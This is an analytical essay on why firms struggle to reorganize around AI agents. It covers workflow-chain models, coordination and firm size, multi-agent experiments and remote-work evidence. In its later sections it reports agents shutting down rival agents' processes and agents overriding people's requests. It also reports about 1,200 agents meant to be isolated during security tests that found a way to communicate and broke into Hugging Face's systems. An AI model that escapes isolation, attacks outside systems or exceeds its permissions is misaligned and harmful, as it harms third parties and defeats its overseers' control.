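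*The Organizational AI Gap* (Mollick, 2026) reports that, according to executives at firms that have adopted AI aggressively, a few teams of two or three people have become 10 to 100 times more productive than they were a year earlier. These teams quickly finish projects that would have taken dozens of people months, but they intrude on the work of the legal, marketing, engineering and sales departments. The result has been political infighting instead of a company-wide productivity boom. Mollick's evidence comes from conversations, so the multiples are impressions, not measurements. *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) also cites executives, who say that most companies have given workers AI tools but have not figured out what to do next.

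Mollick blames much of this on "single-player" AI, in which one person works with one AI system or directs many agents. If 10,000 employees each have a powerful AI, the company has 10,000 private accounts and no advantage as an organization. AI companies have tried to fix this by adding AI to teams as a kind of colleague. In a study Mollick discusses, Google researchers placed an agent on more than 20 real teams for five months. It got a lot of work done, but it also posted a draft poster that its owner did not want others to see, and it took minor problems to senior people. More generally, Mollick finds that when agents need something, they return to whoever started the task instead of going to the right person. Better agents could fix some of these problems without any reorganization, so part of the apparent organizational delay comes from the agents' limited capability.

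The small teams are evidence for both sides. They support the view that organizations must change together, since huge gains in a few places have not spread to the whole company. But the teams did not wait for other departments to change. If a company let them take over the work of the departments they now annoy, it could replace many people without persuading those departments to adopt anything.

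### Whether competition forces faster change

AT&T was a regulated monopoly for most of the period, unlike most companies that now use AI agents. A consulting firm that waited thirty years to reorganize would probably lose its clients to a firm that reorganized sooner.

Feigenbaum and Gross have two answers. The first is that regulation encouraged AT&T to automate, because the company could use the cost of new machines to justify higher rates. Newspapers of the time did report rate increases when cities converted to dial. The second is that other countries were also slow. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, and Australia's conversion lasted from 1912 to 1991. This answer is weak, because the state-owned postal services that ran the telephones in both countries also had little competition. The early history also gives the objection some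 support, since small independent telephone companies were using Strowger's switches years before AT&T, especially in rural areas where it was hard to staff a switchboard day and night.

Economic theory does not settle the matter. In *Monopoly and the Incentive to Innovate When Adoption Involves Switchover Disruptions*, Holmes, Levine and Schmitz describe the textbook rule that a firm should adopt a cheaper process if the savings cover the fixed cost of adoption. Under this rule, competition can slow adoption, because a firm with a smaller share of the market has fewer sales over which to spread the cost. Feigenbaum and Gross cite a study that fits this pattern, in which cement plants with more competitors were less likely to install fuel-efficient kilns.

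The disruption of a changeover, by contrast, deters a monopolist more than a competitive firm. If reorganizing means 1,000 fewer sales, a monopolist that makes $50 on each sale loses $50,000, while a competitive firm that makes $5 loses $5,000. AI agents usually require less equipment than a kiln and disrupt people's jobs more, so competition probably does speed up their adoption.

Competition among farms has not always made them adopt new technology quickly. American farmers adopted hybrid seed corn quickly where it suited local conditions, and according to Feigenbaum and Gross, it did not require dramatic changes in how they farmed. Tractors did require such changes. Rinehart (2024), in *To Understand AI Adoption, Focus on the Interdependencies*, notes that the tractor dates from the 1890s but spread through the Wheat Belt only in the 1920s and the Corn Belt in the 1930s. Tractors also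 cost far more than seed, so the need to reorganize was not the only difference between them.

The example of the two managers suggests why. Suppose a rival completes its joint switch and takes enough customers to lower the value of the old arrangement from 100 to 70. If new tools alone now yield 65 and a new organization alone yields 60, either change alone still loses as much as before, so competition has not made gradual change profitable. But the gain from making both changes has doubled from 30 to 60, which gives the owners a stronger reason to attempt them together.

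Much of the pressure may therefore come from new firms that adopt the new tools and organization from the start, although interviews with companies that have reorganized suggest that established firms can sometimes follow. AT&T was well protected from new competitors because in its early years it refused to connect its network to those of its rivals. Even a better-run telephone company could not offer its customers calls to AT&T's subscribers. Few of the companies now adopting AI agents have such strong protection.

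## The view that agents will take over whole chains of steps at once

A company that struggles to make its departments change together can sometimes avoid the need for them to work together by giving an agent several steps in a row and checking only the final result. This removes the hand-offs between steps. Economists who have modeled this option expect it to matter little while agents are unreliable and a great deal once they improve. On this view, the need for coordination first delays the replacement of human work and then makes it sudden, because each hand-off a firm can avoid is another reason to use agents.

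### One check at the end

Demirer and colleagues model a workflow as a series of steps that must happen in order. In a manual step, a person works without AI. In an augmented step, AI does the work and a person checks it. In an automated step, AI does the work and passes it to another AI step without a human check. Automated steps occur only inside a chain, a run of adjacent AI steps with one human check at the end. For example, a data scientist might define a business question and have an agent find the data, analyze it and draft a report. The data scientist then reads the draft and presents the findings. Finding and analyzing the data are automated steps, drafting the report is augmented, and defining the question and presenting the findings are manual.

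If the check turns up a fault, the agent repeats the whole chain. The expected human time is therefore

human time = time for one check / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

where each q is the probability that AI succeeds at that step. Take three steps that each succeed with probability p, and a check that lasts half an hour. Checking every step costs 3 × 0.5/p, or 1.5/p hours. Checking only the end costs 0.5/p³ hours, which is less once p² exceeds one third, so the chain wins when p is above about 0.58.

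| Success rate per step | Hours if a person checks every step | Hours if a person checks only the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.7 | 2.14 | 1.46 |
| 0.9 | 1.67 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 1.52 | 0.52 |

Letting an agent complete a chain of steps before review also reduces waiting. If each of three steps has a success rate of 0.9, checking every step takes 3.3 checks on average, counting repeats, while checking only the final result takes 1.4. If the reviewer needs a day to get to each check, the average wait falls from 3.3 days to 1.4.

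The formula assumes that the AI's work costs nothing, that its errors at different steps are independent, and that the person catches every fault. It also assumes that checking the end of a chain takes no longer than checking its last step alone. That is often doubtful, since someone checking a report may have to go back to the data. If the final check took an hour instead of half an hour, p would have to exceed about 0.82 for the chain to be worthwhile. If it took an hour and a half, the chain would never be worthwhile.

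### Why a step that people do better may go to AI

Economists usually expect a firm to give each step to whoever does it at the lowest cost. Demirer and colleagues use an example of three consecutive steps to show that this rule can fail for chains. The times below are in minutes, but any unit would work.

| Step | Time by hand | Time for one check | AI's success rate | Expected time with AI and a check |
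|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 25 | 0.95 | 26.3 |
| B | 6 | 3.5 | 0.3 | 11.7 |
| C | 8 | 4 | 0.9 | 4.4 |

If the steps are assigned separately, A and B should go to a person and C to AI, for a total of 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three as a chain, they take 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes. AI is bad at step B, so chaining only B and C would take 14.8 minutes, compared with 10.4 if a person does B and AI does C. AI should do B only because it lies between C and A, which takes a person 25 minutes.

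This chain fails about three times in four, so the result depends heavily on the final check. A person would need 25 minutes to check step A by itself, yet in the model a four-minute check at the end of the chain reveals any error made in step A. That is plausible for software that either passes its tests or fails them, but much less so for a legal opinion.

The order of the steps matters as well as their difficulty. Another of the paper's examples compares two workflows, each with two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. When the easier and harder steps alternate, no chain is worthwhile, and people do everything in 28 units of time. When the two easier steps are next to each other, AI does both and the total time falls to 24.2 units. Both workflows would have the same score on an exposure index.

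### Why the change may be sudden

In the half-hour example, suppose a person could also do each step by hand in half an hour. Checking every step then saves no time, because each check takes as long as the work. The whole job takes an hour and a half by hand, and a three-step chain is faster once the success rate p passes about 0.69. A two-step chain would need a p of 0.71. The firm therefore uses no AI at 0.69 and gives all three steps to an agent at 0.70.

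The firm's costs change more gradually than its division of labor. At the switch, the chain takes almost as long as the people did, and the savings come as AI improves further. Demirer and colleagues give an example of a two-step workflow in which AI succeeds at the easy step with probability α and at the hard one with probability α¹¹. Raising α from 0.5 to about 0.92 cuts human time from 14 units to 10.3. The firm then joins the two steps into a chain, and raising α to 1 cuts the time to 4. A company that judged AI by the savings from earlier improvements would badly underestimate the savings from later ones.

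The effect is larger in longer workflows. With equal steps and equal checks, the best length for a chain is roughly 1/(1 − p) steps, where p is the success rate of each step. That is 10 steps at a success rate of 0.9 and 100 steps at 0.99. A 100-step workflow would take about 14 hours of human checking at 0.9 and 1.4 hours at 0.99.

Philip Trammell's *Workflows and Automation* reaches a similar conclusion from the fact that doing one task makes a worker better at related ones. A 2026 Marginal Revolution blog post, *The import of cross-task productivity*, quotes his example of a programmer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing code and half debugging it. People debug their own code faster than code they have not seen before. If AI writes the code and the programmer is only half as productive at debugging it, the debugging takes eight hours instead of four, and AI saves nothing. If AI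 then learns to debug too, it saves all eight hours.

A firm's low use of a capable tool may therefore be a poor predictor of how much it will use the next version. Trammell also argues that larger-scale automation raises output even more if machines learn from experience as workers do, because a machine can do a wider range of tasks than any one person and apply what it learns from each to the others.

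*Data-Driven Automation* casts doubt on that last point. In its simulations, when tasks are complements, letting machines learn one task from data on another gives automation a one-time boost but doesn't change its slow long-run pace. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because a single workflow can change suddenly while the economy as a whole changes slowly.

In Demirer and colleagues' own model of the economy, firms differ in how well they can use AI, so they reorganize at different times and the total changes smoothly. The conversion of telephone exchanges followed the same pattern. AI agents could be different because thousands of firms rent the same few models, so a single release could make it worthwhile for many of them to hand over whole chains of steps in the same month.

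### Hand-offs between people

Having AI do a whole chain of steps removes hand-offs between people and AI, but firms also choose how many people to divide the remaining work among. In Demirer and colleagues' model, a worker's wage rises with the range of skills the job requires, and the firm pays that wage for every hour, including hours spent on simple tasks and on handing over work. For example, a university could pay a cleaner less than a professor to wipe the board, but it leaves the chore to the professor because finding someone in the middle of a lecture would cost more than it saved.

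AI can lead a firm either to combine jobs or to split them. Suppose an expert paid 3 an hour does a task in one hour, then spends three hours explaining it to a colleague, who is paid 1 an hour and spends two and a half hours on the next task and its hand-off. Together they cost 14.5. One person with both skills would be paid 4 an hour for three and a half hours, or 14, so the firm combines the jobs. If AI takes over the expert's task and leaves an hour of checking that requires only a skill worth 1 an hour, two workers cost 6.5 and one worker with both skills costs 7, so the firm splits the job and adds a hand-off between people.

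AI may also reduce the time hand-offs take, for example by summarizing what the last person did. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* shows that this can lead a firm to change how it divides tasks into jobs, even if AI takes over no tasks. Steady technical progress usually shifts the boundaries between jobs gradually, but a standard format for passing work on can change them abruptly.

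### What the task data show

Demirer and colleagues tested the theory on two collections of workflows. The first comes from O\*NET, an American government database that lists about 18,000 tasks in more than 850 occupations. To see which of these people already give to AI, the researchers used Anthropic's records of millions of conversations with its chatbot, Claude. O\*NET does not give the order of tasks, so they asked the language model GPT-5-mini to put each occupation's tasks in the most reasonable order. The second collection, from the American Productivity & Quality Center, covers 525 business processes with 13,482 steps, in an order that practitioners wrote down.

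If firms hand whole chains of steps to AI, AI steps should be next to each other more often than chance would produce. They were, but the average run was only 1.45 steps long in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes, so most runs were single steps.

A step was also 11 percentage points more likely to be done with AI if an adjacent step was, before adjusting for the type of work. The difference fell to between 4 and 6 points when the researchers compared jobs in the same family, or similar activities in different occupations. That is still sizable, since people used AI for only about 13% of all tasks in O\*NET. AI use two steps away made no clear difference after the same adjustments.

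The theory predicts that firms will use less AI where the steps it could do are scattered, but the results for whole workflows were mixed. In the business processes, a one-standard-deviation increase in scattering was associated with a share of steps done by AI that was 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations lower. In the occupations, the estimates ranged from −0.01 to −0.09 and were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

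Demirer and colleagues suggest that the effect appears where the order of steps is real and disappears where a language model has guessed it. The guessed order remains uncertain, although ten alternative prompts left the conclusions unchanged and the method largely recovered the order of workflows whose true order was known. AI use in the business processes is also uncertain, because the researchers had to infer it for each step from the most similar task in O\*NET.

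A more basic problem is that neither collection shows whether a person checked the work between two AI steps. If someone asks a chatbot for an outline, corrects it and then asks for a draft, the exchange would appear in the data as a chain of two AI steps. The pattern could also arise because neighboring tasks tend to be alike. The conversations date from 2025 and come from a chatbot, so they reveal little about agents that work alone for hours. The results fit the theory, but they are weak evidence that firms have begun to remove checks.

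### When one firm's automation encourages the next

In the models so far, each firm decides without regard to what others do. Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, consider service firms in one region, such as law practices and design studios, whose employees are also customers of the other firms. All the firms already use AI, and each must choose whether to keep a team of specialists to work with it or let it do most of the team's work.

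A firm with a team does better work and keeps more of each dollar of sales after paying for AI, but it must pay salaries even when business is slow. An automated firm has a smaller payroll and pays for AI only as orders arrive. In either case,

profit = share of sales kept after AI fees × sales − payroll

Suppose a team costs $400,000 a year and an automated firm's payroll is $100,000. Firms with teams keep 90 cents of each dollar of sales, and automated firms keep 60 cents. Clients outside the region spend $900,000 a year at each firm, and local employees spend half their wages at the region's firms.

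| | Sales per firm | Profit with a team | Profit if automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All other firms keep their teams | $1,100,000 | $590,000 | $560,000 |
| All other firms automate | $950,000 | $455,000 | $470,000 |

Each firm does best by doing what the others do. No firm gains by automating while the others keep their teams, or by rebuilding its team while the others stay automated, even though every firm earns $120,000 less when all are automated than when all have teams. A firm earns more with a team than by automating once its sales exceed $1 million, which happens when more than a third of firms keep their teams.

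Expecting others to automate speeds up the change here, because it gives a firm a reason to cut its own payroll before sales fall. In a joint switch such as a new invoicing standard, by contrast, firms hold back until others are ready. Banerjee and Wang let firms reorganize at different dates and find that, from the same starting point, firms may rebuild their teams or dismantle them depending on what they expect the others to do. A small improvement in AI can also lead every firm to automate. If automated firms in the example kept 65 cents of each dollar instead of 60, a firm would earn more by automating even if all the others still had teams. All the firms would then automate, and each would earn $517,500 instead of $590,000.

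The result is theoretical, and Banerjee and Wang do not measure the effect in any real region. It requires wages to be an important source of local sales, and it weakens if people who lose their jobs soon find others nearby. If employees in the example spent only a tenth of their wages at local firms, mass automation would reduce each firm's sales by $30,000 instead of $150,000. A law firm with clients all over the country would lose few sales. The model is most relevant to towns where service firms sell mainly to local people.

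### How reliable agents are

Whether it is already worthwhile to give agents long chains of steps depends on how often they succeed without help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), estimates this for tasks that the company's researchers hand to agents. The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. It also varied by type of work, from 79% for watching training runs for problems to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

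OpenAI acknowledges that some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. Even so, the success rates are high enough for chains to be useful. Suppose a task would take a person three hours and checking the agent's work takes half an hour. If each attempt had an independent 46% chance of success, the expected checking time would be 1.1 hours, but this is too optimistic because an agent that fails once will often fail again for the same reason. If the researcher instead gave the agent one try and did the work by hand whenever it failed, the task would take 2.1 hours on average. At the March success rate, the average would have been 2.8 hours, hardly better than working without an agent.

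The figures for longer tasks suggest that agents complete chains of steps more often than the simple formula predicts. If a six-hour task were two independent three-hour tasks, agents would finish 0.46², or 21%, of them, but the reported rate is 35%. Agents may notice and fix some of their own mistakes, or researchers may give them only the long tasks that look manageable.

The assumption that the final check catches everything is weaker. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model on October 6 and withdrew three manuscripts the next day, because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. The company also revised fourteen others that day. Researchers at OpenAI also complained about agents' judgment and about "AI slop", which takes time to sort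 through even when nobody uses it.

### Checks that a firm cannot drop

In the chain model, the firm decides where to put its checks. But some checks belong to other people, such as a customer who wants to approve a design before work continues or an official whose signature the law requires. A firm cannot remove these checks by using a more reliable agent.

Their effect depends on where they fall in the chain. If someone outside the firm must approve the second of the three steps in the half-hour example, the chain splits in two. At a success rate of 0.9, the human time then rises from 0.69 to 1.17 hours. The wait for the outsider's reply can matter much more than the extra work.

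A required approval at the end of a chain may add almost no delay, because the chain needs a check there anyway. The Rundown AI gives an example from Anthropic in which Claude finds the fault in a broken data pipeline, repairs it, tests the repair and then asks an engineer whether to put it into use. The approval comes last, so it does not interrupt the other steps.

Work that consists of a conversation is harder to chain. In *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs*, Burnham reports how Peyman Shahidi, one of the economists behind the chain model, compares teachers with tutors. A teacher prepares lessons in advance, so AI can do several steps of the preparation in a row. A tutor has to wait for the student's answer before deciding what to say next, so there are few steps to chain. An AI tutor could still hold the whole conversation, with nobody checking each reply, if it were reliable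 enough and students and their parents accepted it.

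## The view that firms made of AI agents will coordinate better than people

AI agents seldom keep each other waiting for long, though they may have to wait for students and customers. In a firm made mostly of agents, an agent that finishes a draft at three in the morning can pass it to another, which starts at once. On this view, agents can replace human work even if established companies never solve their coordination problems, because those companies will lose customers to firms without such problems. Whether that happens depends largely on how well agents coordinate with each other.

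### Why agents might coordinate better

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, gives three reasons why human organizations become harder to run as they grow. People have limited attention. Much of what they know is hard to put into words, so hand-offs lose information. And what helps a person's career may not help the firm. Copies of one AI model could avoid all three problems. One copy can give another its complete files and notes, both process them in the same way, and both can work toward the same goal.

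Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, reach a similar conclusion from a model of who should make decisions. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planning is not feasible because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people across the economy. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that powerful AI weakens this objection by turning local knowledge into records and letting a central decision-maker process far more of them. A firm run this way could decide centrally what its departments now negotiate, which would make it easier for them to switch together.

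### How coordination determines a firm's best size

Imas and colleagues distinguish competence, which is skill at tasks, from coordination, which is the ability to work well with others. Their example uses this formula:

output per worker = L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^c / (1 + m)

Here m is the number of workers, human or AI, L is the firm's competence and c is its workers' average coordination ability. The exponential term is the gain from dividing up the work, which is large at first and then levels off. The term (1 + m)^c is the benefit of building on colleagues' work, and dividing by 1 + m reflects the strain of dealing with more colleagues. Output per worker is highest when the firm's size is

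m* = 1.75/(1 − c) − 1

| Coordination ability, c | Best firm size | Output per worker at that size, if L = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 16.5 | 3.9 |
| 0.97 | 57 | 4.9 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.4 |

Doubling competence doubles output per worker but leaves the best firm size unchanged. Better coordination makes larger firms worthwhile. Once c reaches 1, there is no best size, because a larger firm always produces more per worker. Imas and colleagues call AI above this threshold "supercooperative".

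Just above the threshold, the gains from size come very slowly. At c = 1, output per worker approaches 5.75 as the firm grows. To reach twice that, a firm would need about a million agents at c = 1.05 and about a thousand at c = 1.1. Crossing the threshold would therefore matter little at first, except in enormous markets. Imas and colleagues call the formula a little "ad hoc", and their general model makes weaker assumptions, so the sizes in the table are only illustrative.

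### Fourteen people and unlimited copies of AI

The example economy has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, writers score the reverse, and both have a coordination ability of 0.75. Coordinators score 1 at each task, but their coordination ability is 0.97. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its workers' average coding score and average writing score, so it depends more on the lower of the two.

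Six coders working together produce 5 units each, while three coders and three writers produce 13.8 each, even though no individual is more skilled. Adding a coordinator raises the firm's total output from 82.7 to 91. The coordinator earns 2.41 in the firm but would earn 0.70 working alone. Imas and colleagues call this combination of different strengths "mosaic intelligence". Because of it, an AI can outperform the average person and still perform worse than a team of people.

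Firms can also rent any number of identical AI copies for 1 each. The firms sell in a deep market, which can absorb almost unlimited output, and a niche market, where the price falls to zero at 200 units. The paper describes four regimes that differ in what AI does well. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence and ASI for artificial superintelligence.

| Regime | AI's abilities | AI firms | People |
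|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | Both about equal to the human average | About 7 copies each | All 14 keep their jobs, but specialists' pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90 and coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30 |
| Supercompetent AI | Better than everyone at both tasks, with coordination no higher than 1 | About 7 copies each | Specialists serve the niche market, and coordinators work with AI and earn more than specialists (0.48 against 0.39) |
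| Supercooperative AI | Coordination above 1, but not better than the best people at every task | One giant firm in the deep market | Specialists keep their jobs in the niche market, but some coordinators lose theirs |
| ASI | Better than everyone at both tasks and at coordination, which is above 1 | One giant firm in the deep market | Specialists still work in the niche market, but coordinators lose their jobs |

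When AI gets better at tasks, wages fall sharply but AI firms do not grow larger. Coordinators do well compared with specialists as long as they coordinate better than AI, but they are the first to lose their jobs when AI overtakes them. Specialists keep their jobs even under ASI because their wages fall far enough that they are still worth hiring. Imas and colleagues show this only near the ASI threshold and do not work out what happens to jobs if ASI keeps improving.

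They think the model helps explain why AI has changed the economy so little. AI now matches or beats people at many tasks, but it still coordinates poorly.

### Why job losses can be gradual or sudden

To study job losses, Imas and colleagues change only what people can earn outside these firms, raising it from 0.25 to 1, the same as the cost of an AI copy.

In the first case, people and AI already work together in one firm. As AI's score at both tasks rises from 3 to about 3.3, the firm gradually cuts its specialists from 4.6 to none (the model allows fractions of a worker). Each improvement lets the firm replace more of them, while those who remain still add something AI lacks.

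If people and AI work in separate firms, human teams produce 13.8 units per person. AI scores 4 at both tasks, and with a coordination ability of 0.80 its firms produce 12.2 units per copy, so the human teams are cheaper. The AI firms catch up when their coordination ability reaches about 0.85. Just past that point, no human team can cover its costs, and all twelve employed specialists lose their jobs.

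The winning AI firms have only about 11 agents each, so a sudden loss of jobs requires neither a giant firm nor exceptionally cooperative AI. Imas and colleagues warn that a coordination improvement too small to show up on any benchmark could reorganize an economy near its tipping point, so tests of individual AI models could fail to predict the change. They see evidence consistent with this kind of replacement on online freelance platforms, where many people work alone. Both the number of jobs and earnings on these platforms fell after AI arrived.

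"Sudden" here refers to a level of AI ability, not a length of time. In the model, nobody waits for a reply, and getting everyone to switch together is not a problem. An outsider can propose a whole new industry, with payments that leave nobody worse off, and everyone accepts at once. The two managers in the earlier example could not do that. The model therefore shows which firms would win, but not how long that would take. Imas and colleagues present their results as scenarios, not forecasts. They expect regulation, competition among AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts to hinder the rise of a single giant firm.

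### How well agents have worked together

Early teams of AI agents coordinated poorly. Imas and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which teams of language models failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, often because they lost context at hand-offs or did not check each other's work properly. In another 2025 study, adding agents lowered performance by 39% to 70% on planning tasks where each step depended on the last. Those models are now well over a year old, and agents have since completed much larger projects.

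In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents, directed by a researcher, wrote it in 11 days. The project produced 13 million lines of code and 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026).

Anthropic then repeated the Fermat project with 1,000 agents and no researcher directing them. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that they finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times faster than before, and used a third as many tokens, the units of text that a model produces. The comparison overstates the larger team's advantage, because its agents used a newer model and started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 results from the earlier project.

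The first Fermat project also shows what agents need to coordinate. Its early attempts failed because agents lost track of the state of the project. A new platform solved this with a shared map of which statements depended on which, so any agent could find an unproved piece that was ready to work on. Each piece was in a separate file, so agents did not interfere with each other's work. In the November run, the agents used a shared database to claim tasks and record finished work. This is the assignment problem described at the start, which software handles very well.

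Large teams of agents still waste a lot of effort. *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026) reports an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord, who found that using ten times as many agents helps only as much as giving a single agent three to five times as many tokens. In the terms of Imas and colleagues, that is a coordination ability between 0.48 and 0.68. Their example formula would then put the best team size between two and five agents.

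People use larger teams anyway because they finish sooner. In Ord's analysis, four agents used about twice as many tokens in total as one agent, but only half as many each, so in theory they could finish in half the time. If that pattern held, 1,000 agents would finish in about 1/32 of the time and use about 32 times as many tokens. The extra speed is worthwhile if tokens are cheap and the work divides well. As Epoch AI argues about research, extra workers help only if they can do different useful parts of the job at the same time and then combine the results.

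An Anthropic study from August 2026 compared AI agents working as a team with agents working independently. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese account of the study, reports that a team of 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 software vulnerabilities, while independent agents found 21 using about a quarter as many tokens. Much of the difference came from the team's decision to search more of the code. On the same code, the two approaches used about the same number of tokens per vulnerability. When tasks depended on each other, adding agents did not necessarily help, and some groups avoided conflict by dividing the work so completely that they hardly collaborated.

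### When agents have different goals

Agents can agree easily when nothing is at stake. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents chose between two meaningless options and converged on one, although nobody had asked them to agree or rewarded them for it. That ability could help agents settle on conventions such as a common file format, but it is much less useful when each agent would benefit from a different choice.

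Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they treat each other as tools, with clear requests and clear outputs. They do worse as long-lived equals with their own goals and no hierarchy. In one of its experiments, several agents each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and at first did not know about each other. Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026) reports that they began fighting within four hours of noticing one another, and some shut down others' processes. A firm could prevent this conflict by giving its agents compatible instructions, but departments with different targets often give incompatible ones.

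Agents can also recreate the bureaucracy they are supposed to avoid. Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) describes a run in which 50 agents spent three hours in the video game Minecraft, with instructions to build a thriving civilization. The agents set up permits, written rules and a ration ledger, and they asked the agent at the top of the directory for approvals. They sent about 5,900 messages, or one per agent every minute and a half, and spent the run in crowded shelters rationing food. This was only one run of a game, but it suggests that approval queues do not come only from human psychology.

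Even when agents want the same thing, they may fail to pool what they know. In another experiment from the Anthropic study, most groups struggled to reach the right conclusion when the key facts were split among the agents. 冷眸 reports that even the best groups chose the right option only about 85% of the time, less often than a single agent with all the facts. Making the agents more skeptical suppressed correct objections, while keeping them open to each other's claims made them easier to manipulate.

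The study also found that agents built on the same model tend to make the same decisions. Copies may therefore be less likely to catch each other's mistakes, even though their similarity makes hand-offs easier.

Imas and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated during security tests found a way to communicate and exchanged 70,000 messages. They came to share false beliefs about how the tests were graded, and 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents can clearly coordinate at scale, but a firm needs them to do so for its own purposes.

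### Work that other people must accept

Mathematics avoids many of these problems because a computer checks every step. An agent can use a teammate's result without trusting the teammate, and a false proof fails the check however many agents believe it. The computer also takes over much of the work people did to check proofs. Mathematicians needed months to verify Andrew Wiles's original 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Now they mainly have to confirm that the computer's version of the theorem matches the one they have in mind.

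Some commercial work is similar. An agent can test whether a program runs or whether two sets of accounts match, so teams of agents should do well at this kind of work. But tests cover only what somebody thought to test, and a program can pass them all and still not be what the customer wanted. Other work has no such test. A building design is finished only when the client likes it, and a price is settled only when the other side agrees. The mathematical projects are therefore good evidence that agents can divide up a huge job, but weak evidence that they can get people to accept the result.

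People may also struggle to supervise a large team of agents. Davenport (2026) argues in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* that nobody can keep track of more than a small group, perhaps fewer than ten, and wants to outlaw large swarms. The number is a guess, and a manager who checks only finished work could oversee many more agents, at least until the work arrives faster than the manager can check it.

Dealing with another firm's agents is harder than dealing with copies that share a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups of people who shared something, such as a computing budget or a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each person had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents stalled as teams grew, and some overrode other people's requests. A team leader and clear priorities helped agents share a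 budget, though two competing companies may find it hard to agree on a leader. Group orders went better when agents could not order until they had read their messages.

In the contract example, the time saved depends heavily on the other side. The job takes 80 hours, of which 56 are waiting. Suppose half of the waiting is for the firm's own approvals and meetings and half is for the other side. A firm made of agents could remove its own 28 hours of waiting and cut the hands-on work to 1.2 hours. The contract would then take 29.2 hours, which is 2.7 times faster, but even a perfectly coordinated firm of agents would spend 96% of that time waiting for people outside it. If the other side also used agents that replied at once, the contract could take little more than an hour.

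## What remote work shows about the need to work at the same time

Some of the 56 hours of waiting in the contract example are for meetings. Researchers struggled to measure how much office work depends on live contact until March 2020, when the pandemic sent millions of office workers home almost at once. The studies that followed show what happens to work when colleagues stop working in the same room or during the same hours, though they do not involve AI agents.

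People in an office work in the same place at the same time. People who work from home no longer share a place but still share working hours, and a time-zone gap removes some of those shared hours too. Synchronization strictly means sharing hours, but place also matters because people who sit together can talk without arranging it.

### When everyone left the office

Yang, Holtz and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers*, studied Microsoft's move to working from home. Their data covered about 61,000 American employees from December 2019 to June 2020, according to Scimex's *How has working from home changed the workplace?* Some had worked from home before the pandemic, so closing the offices did not change where they worked. Any change in their habits probably had another cause, such as closed schools. The researchers subtracted that change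 from the change among people who had just left the office, and treated the rest as the effect of remote work.

Remote work reduced the time people spent in meetings and calls by 5%, although unscheduled calls increased. People also sent more emails and instant messages. The share of collaboration time spent with contacts in other groups fell by about a quarter, and people added fewer new collaborators and dropped fewer old ones. Yang and colleagues attribute the increase in video meetings in 2020 to the pandemic and not to remote work.

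Many of these effects came as much from colleagues working remotely as from the employee doing so. Someone who stayed at the office while everyone else worked from home would still have had to change how they worked.

The Microsoft study measured communication, not output. *Work from Home & Productivity* (Gibbs, Mengel and Siemroth, 2022) measured both for more than 10,000 professionals over 17 months at HCL Technologies, a large Indian IT services company. HCL gave each employee monthly goals, such as a number of finished pieces of code, and counted only work that met its standards. Software on the employees' computers recorded how long they were actively working.

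Employees kept meeting their goals, and average output fell by at most about half a percentage point. But they worked at least an hour and a half longer each day to do it, and Gibbs and colleagues estimate that output per hour fell by 8% to 19%. In terms of the contract example, the work took more hands-on time but was still finished on schedule.

For 914 of the employees, the researchers also had records of meetings, calls and email. Time in meetings and calls rose by about an hour a week, and time in uninterrupted blocks of at least two hours fell by 1.4 to 2.7 hours a week. Employees who had dealt with many colleagues before the move worked 6 more hours a week after it, compared with 3.5 more for the rest, which suggests that coordination caused much of the extra work. Productivity clearly rose in only five of the company's customer teams, and four of those were in the smaller half, so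 smaller teams may have found it easier to adjust.

These figures are less certain than Microsoft's because everyone at HCL went home at once, so there was no comparison group. Remote work may not have caused the extra meetings, since it reduced meetings at Microsoft. Gibbs and colleagues also report that employees dealt with fewer people, but they find this only after adjusting for a strong upward trend. Without the adjustment, the average number of contacts inside the company rose from 19 to 23. The evidence on hours and productivity is stronger, because both changed as soon as people went home and did not follow infection rates afterward.

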